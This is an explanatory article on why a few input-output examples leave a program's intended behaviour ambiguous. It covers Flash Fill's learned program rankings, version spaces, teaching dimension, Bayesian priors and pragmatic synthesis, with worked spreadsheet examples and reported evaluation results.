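# Intent ambiguity when tasks are specified by a few input and output examples

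## Why a few examples leave a task open

Programming by example produces a program from pairs of inputs and outputs, instead of from code or a written description. A person does a task by hand once or twice, and a system looks for a rule that gives the same results and applies it to the rest of the data. "Program" here means any rule that turns inputs into outputs, whether or not the person sees it as code. The best-known product of this kind is Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. The user types the result they want beside one row of a column, and Excel fills in the others. Gulwani and Jain (2019) state in *Programming by Examples* that 99% of computer users do not program, and researchers built such tools mainly for these users.

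Specifying a task by examples is a method of program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a statement of what they should do. Traditionally that statement was a logical formula. A formula for sorting requires that, for every possible list, the output contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. An example specifies the output for only one input. Examples are much easier to write than formulas, and they make the search for a program easier because the system can work with concrete values. But Gulwani and Jain call them a "highly ambiguous" form of the user's intent because too many programs match a small number of them. A language model that has to infer a task from a few examples in its prompt faces the same difficulty.

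### One row of a spreadsheet

*Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) gives a small case of the difficulty. An Excel user had a column of four addresses and wanted the city from each. The user entered "Cambridge" for the first, "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145", and left the other three to the system.

One rule that fits is "take the third alphabetic token", where an alphabetic token is an unbroken run of letters. The first three are "Flyer", "Dr" and "Cambridge". Another rule that fits is "take the text between the first and second comma". Here is what the two rules give on all four rows.

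| Address | Third alphabetic token | Text between first and second comma |
|---|---|---|
| 243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145 | Cambridge | Cambridge |
| 512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911 | Los | Los Angeles |
| 64 128th St,Seattle, WA 98102 | Seattle | Seattle |
| 560 Heal St,San Mateo, CA 94129 | San | San Mateo |

Both rules are consistent programs, meaning that they give the required output on every example so far. Their outputs differ on the Los Angeles row, so that row is a distinguishing input, an input on which two or more consistent programs give different outputs. The San Mateo row is another. The two rules happen to give the same output on the Seattle row, because the "th" in "128th" counts as a run of letters and puts "Seattle" in third place. A user who added Seattle as a second example would do more work without helping the system choose between these two rules.

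Some rival rules give the same output as the intended rule on every row of the user's data. For example, "take the text between the first and last comma" matches the intended rule on all four addresses because each has exactly two commas. If the user adds a row such as "90 Elm St,Boston, MA 02118, USA" next month, this rule will return "Boston, MA 02118". The rules described here are a tiny sample, since Flash Fill finds more than a million expressions that extract "Cambridge" from the first row.

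### Counting what remains

When a task has few possible inputs, we can count the policies that fit a set of examples. Suppose an office decides whether to pay an expense claim from three yes-or-no facts: whether there is a receipt, whether the amount is under the limit, and whether a manager agreed beforehand. These facts can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. A policy assigns "pay" or "refuse" to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible policies. Four examples with different combinations fix four of the eight answers, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 policies that fit the examples.

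Eight of those 16 policies pay any given fifth claim and eight refuse it, because each policy that pays it has a counterpart that differs only on that claim. After seven examples, two policies are left, and they disagree about the one remaining claim. In general, with n possible inputs and k distinct examples, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ yes-or-no functions fit the examples. With ten facts per claim there are 1,024 possible claims, and a user who labelled 1,000 of them would still leave 2²⁴ policies, nearly 17 million.

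Spreadsheet cells hold text of any length, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, make the general point that infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of inputs and disagree elsewhere. Two programs that return the same output for every input count as one candidate for the user, even if their code differs.

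Every working system considers only a limited set of programs, called its hypothesis space. In most older systems, a domain-specific language (DSL) defines this space. A DSL is a small programming language built for one kind of task, such as cutting up and joining text. The programs in the hypothesis space that are consistent with the examples so far make up the version space, a term from the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell. Each new example either shrinks the version space or leaves it unchanged. If every program in the version space gives the same output on a new input, the system can safely use that output, provided that the intended program was in the hypothesis space. If the outputs differ, the system needs information beyond the existing examples to choose between them.

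### Bayes' rule for programs

Probability theory has a compact way of writing down where that something else enters. A prior assigns each program f a plausibility p⁰(f) before any example arrives. After a set D of examples, each an input x with its output y, the plausibility of f becomes

p(f | D) ∝ p⁰(f) × ∏ 1{f(x) = y},

where the product runs over the examples and 1{f(x) = y} is an indicator: it equals 1 if the program gives the required output and 0 if it does not. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all programs makes the results add up to 1. This is the form that Chan and Cotterell use, for programs that always return the same output for the same input.

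Suppose the hypothesis space for the address column holds five rules, with invented prior probabilities: between the first and second comma (0.30), first alphabetic token (0.25), third alphabetic token (0.20), last number (0.15), and between the first and last comma (0.10). The Cambridge example eliminates "first alphabetic token", which gives "Flyer", and "last number", which gives "02145". The priors of the three remaining rules add up to 0.60. Dividing each by that total gives 0.50 for the first and second comma, 0.33 for the third alphabetic token, and 0.17 for the first and last comma. If the user then fills in "Los Angeles", the third alphabetic token rule drops to zero and the two comma rules rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

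The first comma rule was three times as plausible as the other before any example, and it still is after two. An example can remove programs, but it does not change the relative odds of those that remain. The system therefore had its preference among consistent programs before the user typed anything. The formula also does not depend on why the user filled in one row instead of another, so the indicator is the same whether the user picked an example with great care or used the one that happened to be at the top of the sheet.

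### Why some bias is unavoidable

Machine-learning researchers call such a preference a bias, a term that doesn't imply unfairness here. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey of how learning systems select their biases, use Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for preferring one generalization to another "other than strict consistency with the instances". The tied vote over the fifth expense claim essentially illustrates Mitchell's argument that learners need a bias. A learner that admits every possible function and has no preference among them can only repeat the answers it has seen.

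The philosopher Nelson Goodman had reached a similar conclusion in the 1950s, using an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that emeralds dug up after the date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. The spreadsheet equivalent would be "take the text between the commas in the first 500 rows and the postcode after that".

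Goodman argued that whether a definition needs a date depends on the vocabulary one starts from, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject it. If "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) are the basic words, then "green" has to be defined with a date, as grue if examined before it and bleen otherwise. The logical form of the two hypotheses therefore gives no reason to prefer either. Goodman preferred "green" because people have made many successful predictions with it and none with "grue", which makes "green" the more entrenched word. A system does something similar when it learns from thousands of earlier spreadsheet tasks which rules people tend to want.

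Simplicity is the other obvious candidate. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed a prior that depends on the length of the programs that produce the data when run on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Roughly, each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as plausible. Solomonoff presented few rigorous results at the time. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, later argued that this combination of Bayes' rule and program length is the right formal account of inductive reasoning in general.

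Preferring the shortest rule helps less than it sounds when only one row is filled in. A rule's length depends on the language it is written in, as Goodman's argument suggests. A rule that is short in a language with a built-in "city" operation is long in a language without it. Switching languages changes every rule's length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between them. That amount stops mattering over a long run of data, but one or two examples cannot outweigh it. The shortest rule is also not reliably the one people want. "Third alphabetic token" is a very short description, and Singh and Gulwani present the address column as one of several cases where simple features such as size do not pick out a correct program.

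Whether a learner can make up for the lack of a good bias by waiting for more data depends on the kind of data it gets. In 1967, Mark Gold studied learners that try to identify a language from an endless stream of data. The Wikipedia article *Language identification in the limit* gives the criterion for success: the learner may make a finite number of wrong guesses, but must then settle permanently on a correct one. Gold found that learners given only sentences from the language cannot identify even the class of regular languages, one of the simplest classes in formal grammar. If they are also told which strings are not in the language, they can identify the far larger class of context-sensitive languages.

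Each input-output pair rules out every program that would return a different output for that input. Suppose a learner has a fixed list of programs that includes the right one, all of which finish running on every input, and it always guesses the first program consistent with the examples so far. If the examples eventually cover every input, they will rule out each wrong program ahead of the right one, and the learner will settle on the right program. But the learner can't necessarily tell when this has happened, because an example that contradicts its current guess may come arbitrarily late. Until then, its guess depends on the order of the list, which is again a bias. A spreadsheet user may give only three examples, which is too few to rely on this eventual convergence.

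A programming-by-example system can build in bias by leaving programs out of the hypothesis space or by keeping them and ranking them low. In the formula, leaving a program out amounts to giving it a prior of zero, so no number of examples will bring it back. A poor ranking does less lasting harm because the right program reaches the top once examples have eliminated those above it. A designer who is unsure should therefore prefer a large space with a careful ranking, though a large space is harder to search.

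### How many well-chosen examples are enough

Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns turned the question round and asked how few examples a helpful teacher could get away with. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, consider rules that answer yes or no. A teaching sequence for a rule is a list of examples that only that rule, out of the whole hypothesis space, is consistent with. The teaching dimension of a hypothesis space C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

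TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (min over teaching sequences τ for c of |τ|).

The examples must work for any learner that considers only rules consistent with them. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could agree to use the choice of input as a code for the rule's name.

If each rule can only require a fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules over five yes-or-no facts. Five examples are enough to identify the rule that accepts a case when the first fact is false and the second and fifth are true. The teacher first shows two accepted cases, one with the third and fourth facts both false and one with both true, which shows that those two facts don't matter. The teacher then changes each of the three relevant facts in the first case, one at a time, and the rule rejects all three resulting cases. Goldman and Kearns prove that, with r relevant facts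 out of n, the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1 examples is enough and no teacher can use fewer. If the rule could instead be any of the 2³² functions of five facts, the teacher would have to show all 32 possible cases.

Specifying a rectangle on a grid takes six examples: two opposite corners inside it and four points just outside, one beyond each side. In d dimensions, it takes 2 + 2d. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways of getting examples to locate a cut-off point on a line. With n random examples, the expected error falls in proportion to 1/n. If the learner chooses its own questions, the error falls like 1/2ⁿ. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, one on either side.

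Random examples are especially bad at revealing rare exceptions. Chan and Cotterell note that a program that differs from the intended one on a fraction ε of inputs matches all m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. A program that is wrong on one row in a hundred therefore has about an 82% chance of passing 20 randomly chosen rows.

Even a perfect teacher may need every possible example to teach a simple rule. Suppose the hypothesis space contains a rule that accepts every input and, for each input, a rule that accepts everything except that input. To teach the first rule, the teacher has to show every input, because each example eliminates only one rival. The teaching dimension is therefore |C| − 1, the largest possible for a space of |C| rules. If the exceptionless rule is removed from the space, the teaching dimension falls to 1, because showing the exception identifies the rule.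 A user who wants the text between the commas in all 10,000 rows has the same problem as the teacher, since examples can't exclude "except in row 714" unless row 714 is among them. A prior that ranks exceptionless rules higher solves this problem, but it can miss an exception that the user wanted.

Singh and Gulwani point out that a more expressive DSL can handle more tasks but requires more examples for each. The choice of example also matters. In the address column, if the only candidates are the two comma rules and the alphabetic rule, the single row "90 Elm St,Los Angeles, CA 90012, USA", with the answer "Los Angeles", is enough to identify the intended rule. The two-word city rules out the alphabetic rule, and the third comma rules out "first and last comma". But a user would have to know about the other candidates to think of such a row, and people who use these tools generally don't.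 Even for a computer that knows the candidates, finding the shortest teaching sequence is hard. Goldman and Kearns show that it amounts to choosing the fewest sets that together cover a collection of objects, an NP-hard problem for which no fast general method is known.

Alternatively, the system can choose the inputs and ask the user about them. In the worst case, it needs at least as many questions as a perfect teacher needs examples (the teaching dimension), because any questions and answers that identify the rule with certainty could also serve as the teacher's examples. A system can use fewer questions only by accepting some risk of error or relying on a prior.

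### Four kinds of unclear request

So far, the ambiguity has been about the task. In another example, from Gulwani and Jain, the user extracts "1993" from "Missing page numbers, 1993", which fits both "the first number" and "the last number". The input "64-67, 1995" separates the two, because its first number is 64 and its last is 1995. In cases like this, the user knows what they want, a program for it exists, and the system will find it with more examples. Three other situations look much the same from outside, because the system again can't determine what to put in a cell, but they need different treatment.

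An input can be ambiguous even when the task is clear. If the task is to extract the month from "03/04/2025", the answer is March in the American format and April in the European one. If the whole column follows one convention, the system only has to choose between two programs, and a row like "25/04/2025" shows that the day comes first. Gulwani and Jain suggest learning such a preference for each user or organization. But if the column merges files from two countries, the same string should give March in one row and April in another. No program that takes only the string as input can be right on both, and more examples will only contradict each other. The system needs more information about each row, such as which file it came from.

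Because the indicator gives zero probability to any program that fails an example, a single mistaken example can rule out the intended program. Suppose the user fills in four rows correctly except for typing "Seatle" for Seattle. The comma rule now fails an example, so its probability drops to zero and stays there whatever the user does next. If nothing else in the hypothesis space fits, the version space is empty, which at least shows that something is wrong. A rich language may make the problem worse, because it can contain a program that follows the comma rule but prints "Seatle" for that one address. The usual remedy is to replace the zero with a small probability of error. If the comma rule has a prior of 0.3, the program with the exception has a prior of one in a million, and that particular typo has a probability of one in ten thousand, the comma rule is about 30 times as plausible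 as the other program. The drawback is that a genuine exception now looks like a typing error, and the user may have to repeat it before the system accepts it. Chan and Cotterell assume a fixed target program and an oracle (whoever or whatever answers the system's questions) that always returns that program's output, so their guarantees do not extend to a user who makes mistakes.

The same assumption fails in a different way when the user has not decided what they want. One address in the column reads "Minneapolis/St Paul", and the person who wanted "the city" has never considered whether that means the first name, both names or a blank cell. If two programs differ only on this row, there is no fact yet about which one the user intends. If asked, the user will make up an answer on the spot and may give a different one next week. A system that treats this answer as evidence of a settled intention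 could eliminate programs that would have worked well on the other rows. It would often do better to fill in the rest of the column and mark that cell for the user to check.

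## Flash Fill in Excel: ranking the programs that fit one example

Flash Fill began with a study of Excel help forums. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, found that people asking for help mostly described their task with examples. In one thread, a user wanted to extract phone numbers from lines of mixed text. An expert replied with a program that took the 12 characters after a square bracket. When the user posted a row without a bracket, the expert switched to a program that looked for the first hyphen. That failed on a row containing the name "GEDA-MARY", but a third program, which looked for the pattern ???-???-????, worked on the whole sheet. Such exchanges could take days, and Gulwani wanted software to do the expert's part in seconds.

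Ellis and Gulwani (2017) report in *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* that Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from a single example. Flash Fill therefore depends on its ranking function, which orders the programs that fit the example by score so that the system can pick one.

### A language for cutting and joining text

A program in Gulwani's DSL builds its output by joining pieces in order. Each piece is usually either a constant, which is the same on every row, or a substring of the input. A loop can also repeat a piece, for example to turn "International Business Machines" into "IBM" by taking every capital letter.

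To extract a substring, the program specifies a start and an end position. It can give a position as a fixed number of characters from either end of the cell or describe the text around that position. The expression Pos(r₁, r₂, c) means the c-th place where the text just before matches the pattern r₁ and the text just after matches r₂. Patterns are sequences of tokens, such as a run of digits, a run of letters, a comma, or the start of the cell.

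Text is often easier to describe by its boundaries than by its contents. One forum user wanted to extract the quantity from product lines such as "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ", where other rows ended in "15Z" or "1 PK". No token matches all of these quantities, but a short program can take everything from the first number to the end of the cell.

Gulwani kept the patterns simple so that the system could list every pattern that matches at a given place. The patterns can't include alternatives such as "a comma or a semicolon", but conditions at the top level of the program partly make up for this. For example, a program with three branches can extract the month from "01/21/2001", "22.02.2002" and "2003-23-03" by checking whether the cell contains a slash, a dot or a hyphen. The system groups the examples into as few branches as it can find, because a program with a separate branch for every example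 would easily fit the examples but would not generalize to new rows.

### Storing ten million programs

Singh and Gulwani describe a user who wanted to put "Mr." before every name in a column and typed "Mr. Roger" beside "Roger". The "M" has to be a constant because the name has no "m". The "r" could also be a constant, but it could instead be the last letter of "Roger", or the first letter changed to lower case. Flash Fill finds more than 1,000 expressions that produce this "r" from the input and more than 10,000 that produce "Roger". Any expression for the "r" can be combined with any expression for "Roger", so more than 10⁷ programs fit this one example.

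The system can't score ten million programs one by one while the user waits, so it stores them in a form that shares their common parts. One kind of sharing uses the independence of a substring's two positions. Suppose the task is to extract "706" from "425-706-7709". The start could be "after the first hyphen", "before the second number" or "after the fourth character". The end could be "before the last hyphen", "after the second number" or "after the seventh character". Any start works with any end, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 programs, but the system only stores two lists with 3 + 3 = 6 entries. In general, if an operation takes n independent arguments with sets of candidates E₁ to Eₙ, then

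number of programs = |E₁| × |E₂| × … × |Eₙ|, and storage ∝ |E₁| + |E₂| + … + |Eₙ|.

With 100 candidates for each of two positions, 200 stored entries stand for 10,000 programs.

The other kind of sharing is among the ways to cut up the output. "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, counting the space, with eight gaps between them. A program may or may not start a new piece at each gap, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to cut the string. Flash Fill represents them all with a graph of ten nodes, one for each position from the start of the output to the end. An edge runs from each node to every later node, for a total of 45. Each edge stands for one stretch of the output, such as "r" or "Roger", and holds the expressions that produce it. A path from the first node to the last is one way to cut up the output, and choosing one expression from each edge along the path gives a complete program. The number of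 edges grows with the square of the output's length, while the number of ways to cut it doubles with every added character.

The system can even count the programs without listing them. Let w(i, j) be the number of expressions on the edge from node i to node j, and N(j) the number of ways to produce the output up to node j. Then N(0) = 1 and

N(j) = Σ N(i) × w(i, j), summed over all nodes i before j.

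If every edge held only its constant, N would run 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, reaching 256 at the last node.

A second example produces a second graph, and the system intersects the two to keep only the programs that handle both. If the user adds the input "Simon" with the output "Mr. Simon", the system drops every program that copied the "r" of "Mr." from the input, because "Simon" contains no "r".

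This storage method also works for much larger version spaces. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) extended the language so that programs could look up values in tables, such as an item's price from its name and a date. A typical task then had about 10²⁰ expressions consistent with the examples, which the system stored in a structure averaging 600 symbols.

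### Why "prefer the simplest" fails

The first version of Flash Fill ranked programs by simplicity, but different measures of simplicity favour different programs. If simplicity means having the fewest pieces, the simplest program for the example above is a single constant that prints "Mr. Roger" on every row. A designer can exclude programs made only of constants, but the choice among the rest still depends on the measure. The table compares two programs for the "Mr." task with two for another of Singh and Gulwani's cases, in which a user typed "M.Sipser" beside "Mark Sipser".

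| Program | Pieces | Constant characters | Output on the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr. " + whole name | 2 | 4 | Mr. Simon |
| "M" + first letter in lower case + ". " + whole name | 4 | 3 | Ms. Simon |
| "M." + last word | 2 | 2 | M.Johnson |
| First letter + "." + last word | 3 | 1 | L.Johnson |

The next person in the second column is Louis Johnson, so the intended output is "L.Johnson". Of the two programs for each task, the one with fewer pieces gives the right result for Simon but the wrong one for Johnson. Choosing the program with fewer constant characters instead gives the right result for Johnson but the wrong one for Simon. The "r" in "Mr." and the "M" in "M.Sipser" are both single letters that also occur in the input, but the "r" should be a constant and the "M" should come from the input.

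Gulwani's 2011 ranking preferred, among other things, programs with fewer pieces, general tokens over narrow ones, and substrings of the input over constants. It preferred substrings because text that the user meant as a constant is unlikely to appear in the input too. This holds for a long string, but a single letter often appears in a name by chance. Gulwani acknowledged that some of these choices were subjective, though they had worked well in practice.

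### Learning the ranking from other people's tasks

Singh and Gulwani replaced the fixed preferences with weights learned from tasks from the Excel team and help forums. Each task came with five examples. For each example, the system computed all the programs consistent with it. It labelled a program correct if it also fitted the other four examples and incorrect otherwise, so nobody had to write the intended programs by hand. The labels are reliable only if the five examples are varied enough, since a wrong program that fits all five is labelled correct.

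The ranking function gives each program a score f = w₀ + w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ, where the g's are measured features of the program and the w's are the learned weights. There is a separate function for each level of the stored structure:

- For a pair of positions, the features include how often their token patterns occur in the training data and how long the patterns are.
- For a single piece, they include whether it is a constant, its length relative to the input and output, whether its case changes, and whether the pieces beside it are constants.
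- For a whole program, they include the number of pieces and the sum, product, highest and lowest of the pieces' scores.

These features let the system treat the two single letters differently. The "r" in "Mr. Roger" is one ninth of the output and has constants on both sides, which suggests it is a constant too. The "M" in "M.Sipser" is also short, but it is a capital letter whose case stays the same, and "take the first capital letter" is a common operation in users' tasks. The learned weights determine how much each feature counts.

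Search engines usually learn to put all relevant documents above all irrelevant ones, or to put the most relevant document first. Flash Fill needs only one correct program at the top, because any correct program fills the column properly. Singh and Gulwani therefore minimized

L = Σ sign(highest score of an incorrect program − highest score of a correct program),

where the sum runs over the training examples. Each example adds 1 if an incorrect program comes first and subtracts 1 if a correct one does. Suppose the correct programs score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and the incorrect ones 0.8 and 0.7. A method that compared every correct program with every incorrect one would find four of the six pairs in the wrong order. Under this loss the example is a full success, because 0.9 is the highest score. The training method, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, which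 requires a smooth function. Singh and Gulwani replaced the sign and the maximum with smooth approximations and restarted the process from 1,000 random sets of weights to avoid poor solutions.

To find the top program, the system works through the graph from left to right, keeping only the best-ranked path to each node, as Dijkstra's algorithm does with shortest paths. For "Mr. Roger", it examines 45 edges instead of 256 paths. This works only if the better of two partial paths to a node stays better whatever follows, so Singh and Gulwani chose whole-program features that they could update one piece at a time.

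The evaluation used 175 tasks, some to learn the ranking's weights and the rest for testing. The average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 with the simplicity ranking to 1.48 with the learned ranking. In one split with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking needed a single example for 91 of them, or 74%, while the simplicity ranking never succeeded with one. Two examples were enough for 110 tasks with the learned ranking and for 18 with the simplicity ranking. The learned ranking added about 20 milliseconds per task on average. When only a fifth of the tasks were used for training, it still needed an average of just 1.52 examples.

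The simplicity ranking failed completely when given one example, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would against a stronger baseline. In *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time*, Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues (2019) tried several rankers on 640 test tasks with a later version of the language. Their "shortest program" ranker excluded programs consisting of a single constant and found the intended program from one example in 37% of tasks. The tasks differed from those of 2015, so the figures are not directly comparable.

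| Ranker | Correct with one example | Correct with two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 22% | 60% |
| Shortest program | 37% | 69% |
| Fewest and shortest constants | 38% | 60% |
| Short programs with few constants | 44% | 72% |
| Learned from 100 other tasks | 67% | 83% |
| Hand-tuned, shipped in Microsoft products | 72% | 85% |

On these tasks, the learned ranker did about as well with one example as the shortest-program ranker did with two. The hand-tuned ranker did slightly better than the learned one, but its expert developers had tuned it over about two years, using the test tasks as well as others. The learned ranker got its weights from 100 tasks without expert tuning, although people had designed its features for each operation in the language.

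Natarajan and colleagues also trained their ranker on parts of programs. Flash Fill's successors split a task into smaller ones, such as producing the "N" and the "Y" of "NY" from "New York", and keep only the top-scoring candidates for each. If the right part scores badly, the system never builds the right program. They labelled a part correct if it appeared in at least one correct program. Adding parts to the training data raised one-example accuracy from 63% to 67%.

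The two papers give different accounts of what Excel used. Singh and Gulwani write that their learned ranking played a "pivotal role" in making Flash Fill usable for millions of people. Natarajan and colleagues, who include Gulwani, state that nobody had implemented the 2015 method in a system that demonstrated real-time synthesis, and describe the ranker that Microsoft was then shipping as hand-tuned. The improvement measured in the 2015 experiment holds under either account, but it is not firm evidence of how well Excel's Flash Fill performed.

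### Judging a program by its outputs

These rankers rank programs mostly by their structure. Ellis and Gulwani found a simple task on which this went wrong. A user types "Dr. Rebecca" beside "Rebecca", and the next row is "Oliver". PROSE, the Microsoft software library that grew out of Flash Fill, returned "Do. Oliver" because its program built the "r" in "Dr." from the first letter of the input. PROSE ranked this program above the correct one because it favoured programs with fewer constants and programs that take text from the start of the input. A ranking that Ellis and Gulwani learned from program structure alone made the same mistake.

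They added two sources of evidence. One is the trace, the sequence of steps a program takes on a given input. In its trace, the wrong program extracts the "R" twice, once for the title and again as part of the full name. People seldom want a program that extracts overlapping parts of the input, so a penalty for overlap is enough to demote the wrong program.

The other source is the set of outputs for the rest of the column. Suppose a user turns "[CPT-00350" into "[CPT-00350]". Adding a bracket to every row is a simple rule, but a later cell already reads "[CPT-115]" and would become "[CPT-115]]". Ellis and Gulwani's system runs each candidate program on all the rows and looks for a description D of the results, made up of one or more text patterns. It then scores the outputs by

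θ · φ(D) + Σ log P(y | D),

where the sum runs over the outputs that the user typed. The first term uses learned weights θ on features of the description. It favours outputs that fall into a few patterns, are not empty, and belong to familiar categories such as names or cities. The second term is higher when the user's own outputs are typical of the description. The doubled bracket breaks the pattern of the other rows, so the more complex program that adds a bracket only where one is missing comes out ahead.

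Ranking programs by their outputs gives the system a prior that depends on the rows the user has not filled in, whereas a preference for short programs is the same for every spreadsheet. The unfilled rows give the system more information without extra work from the user. But this preference can lead the system to choose the wrong program if the user wants an odd-looking result on some rows, such as a company's full name in a column of surnames.

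Ellis and Gulwani tested their system on 447 text-transformation tasks. It got every row right in 83.5% of the tasks it had not seen in training when it used structure, traces and outputs together. It scored 66.5% with outputs alone and 57.9% with structure alone. PROSE scored 76.4%, even though its designers had tuned it to these same tasks. On 488 other tasks, which involved extracting tables from text files, the combined system scored 69.2% and PROSE 65.8%.

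The tests favoured all of these systems because the researchers added examples to each task until a correct program was among the top 1,000 candidates to be ranked, though one example was enough for 91% of the text-transformation tasks. Listing 1,000 candidates took 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.45 seconds for the top one alone. Ellis and Gulwani suggested showing ordinary users a quick answer first and computing a better one in the background in case they rejected the first.

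### What a better ranking leaves unsolved

A ranking function always puts some program first, even when the evidence is weak. In the 2019 tests, even the best rankers chose a wrong program in more than a quarter of tasks specified by one example. Some wrong outputs, such as "Do. Oliver", are easy to spot, but "Ms. Simon" looks plausible in a list of names, and a user with thousands of rows may never notice it.

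Gulwani's prototype, an Excel add-in called QuickCode, filled each cell with the top-ranked program's output and highlighted the cell if other consistent programs gave a different one. The user could right-click to choose an alternative or type a new answer, which then became another example. Highlighting works well once a few examples have narrowed the version space. After a single example, it would mark nearly every cell, because the program that prints "Mr. Roger" on every row is still consistent. To be useful, the highlighting must depend on how plausible the competing programs are. Later interfaces that show users the alternatives had the same problem.

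Ranking also can't select a program that the language doesn't contain. Gulwani found that the 2011 language could not turn a date into a day of the week. If a user types "Tuesday" beside "14/06/2011", a program that prints "Tuesday" on every row still fits the example, so the system can return it. Only a second example with a different day would rule it out.

Adding operations to the language solves such cases but lets more programs fit the examples for tasks that used to be easy. In the "Dr. Rebecca" example, the only "r" in "Rebecca" is the capital at the start, so a language that can't change a letter's case has to treat the "r" in "Dr." as a constant. With an operation for lower case, which users need for other tasks, a program can instead take that "r" from the first letter of the name, which would turn "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver". Gulwani called this trade-off between expressiveness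 and the number of examples a dilemma.

A good ranking softens the trade-off. If it puts programs with the new operation near the bottom, simple tasks need no more examples than before, but a user who wants the new operation has to give more. Results for the 2012 table-lookup language suggest that the number of extra examples can be modest when the added operations suit the tasks. Gulwani and colleagues report that, despite roughly 10²⁰ consistent expressions, the language needed one example for 70% of more than 50 tasks and never more than three.

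The right order also differs between users. Natarajan and colleagues give the example of turning 112 into 110, which could mean rounding to the nearest ten or rounding towards zero. The two rules give different results for 117. One of their rankers learned to prefer rounding towards zero, apparently because that rule also gave correct results in many training tasks. To reverse the preference, the researchers repeated three relevant training tasks ten times each and retrained the ranker. A company could adjust its ranking this way, but the new order would be worse for anyone who wants the less common rule.

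### Filling by example in Excel in 2026

Flash Fill is still part of Excel. As the user begins to type a second result, Excel shows its suggestions for the rest of the column in grey, according to Office Watch's *Excel Flash Fill Magic* (2026). The user can press Enter to accept them or keep typing to ignore them. Microsoft's *Enable Flash Fill in Excel* says that users can also start Flash Fill with Ctrl+E. In one of Office Watch's examples, Flash Fill joins first and last names and leaves out the middle names. When the user adds a middle name to one of the results, Excel updates the other rows to match. The correction acts as a further example, but the user has to notice the omission first.

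Flash Fill leaves plain text in the cells, so the results don't change when the data does. Microsoft announced a successor, Formula by Example, in 2023. Solodkin (2023) explains in *More on Formula by Example* that it uses the same kind of search and ranking but produces an ordinary Excel formula. It also handles dates and arithmetic. According to an October 2025 update to that post, it is available in Excel for the web and, with a Copilot subscription, in Excel for Windows. Web users without a subscription can use it only in Excel tables.

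Microsoft has also tried putting a language model directly into cells with the COPILOT() function, which let users describe a task in words as part of a formula. TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* (2026) reports that the function never had a full public launch, and Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) gave 14 September 2026 as the date Microsoft would switch it off.

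A visible formula lets users see which program the system chose, if they can read it. The formula can also keep producing results in situations the examples didn't cover. A commenter on Solodkin's post pointed out that Formula by Example numbers a table's rows with =ROW()-1, which subtracts one from the row's position on the sheet. This is correct while the table's header is in the sheet's first row, but if someone inserts a row above the table, the numbering starts at 2. The commenter suggested subtracting the header's row number instead, which gives the same numbers in the original sheet and stays correct when the table moves.

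## Pragmatic synthesis: inferring the program from the user's choice of examples

Pragmatic synthesis treats the user's choice of examples as further evidence of the intended program. The name comes from pragmatics, the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Flash Fill's ranking ignores why the user chose a particular example, but people usually consider this when they interpret each other's examples. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru et al., 2024) introduces the idea with a request for a pattern that matches "123-7890". Most listeners will think of phone numbers, although a pattern that matches any text would also fit, because someone who wanted the catch-all pattern would be unlikely to pick such a specific string.

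### The size principle

The simplest version of this reasoning assumes only that the examples come at random from the things that the rule accepts. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, showed eight people a few numbers that a hidden rule accepted and asked how likely it was to accept others between 1 and 100. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave powers of two ratings near 1 and everything else ratings near 0. "Even numbers" fits these examples too, but it accepts 50 numbers, while there are only six powers of two from 2 to 64. If a rule h accepts |h| numbers, the probability of drawing a particular list X of n examples from them is

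p(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ if h accepts every number in X, and 0 otherwise.

Four random draws are therefore about 4,800 times as likely to give this list under "powers of two" as under "even numbers", compared with only about eight times for a single example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Among the rules that fit, those covering fewer numbers gain weight over those covering more, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Participants' answers also became more specific with more examples. After seeing only 16, they rated most numbers similarly, with slightly higher ratings for numbers like 8 and 17. A Bayesian model with the size principle accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 74% for a model that treated all consistent rules alike.

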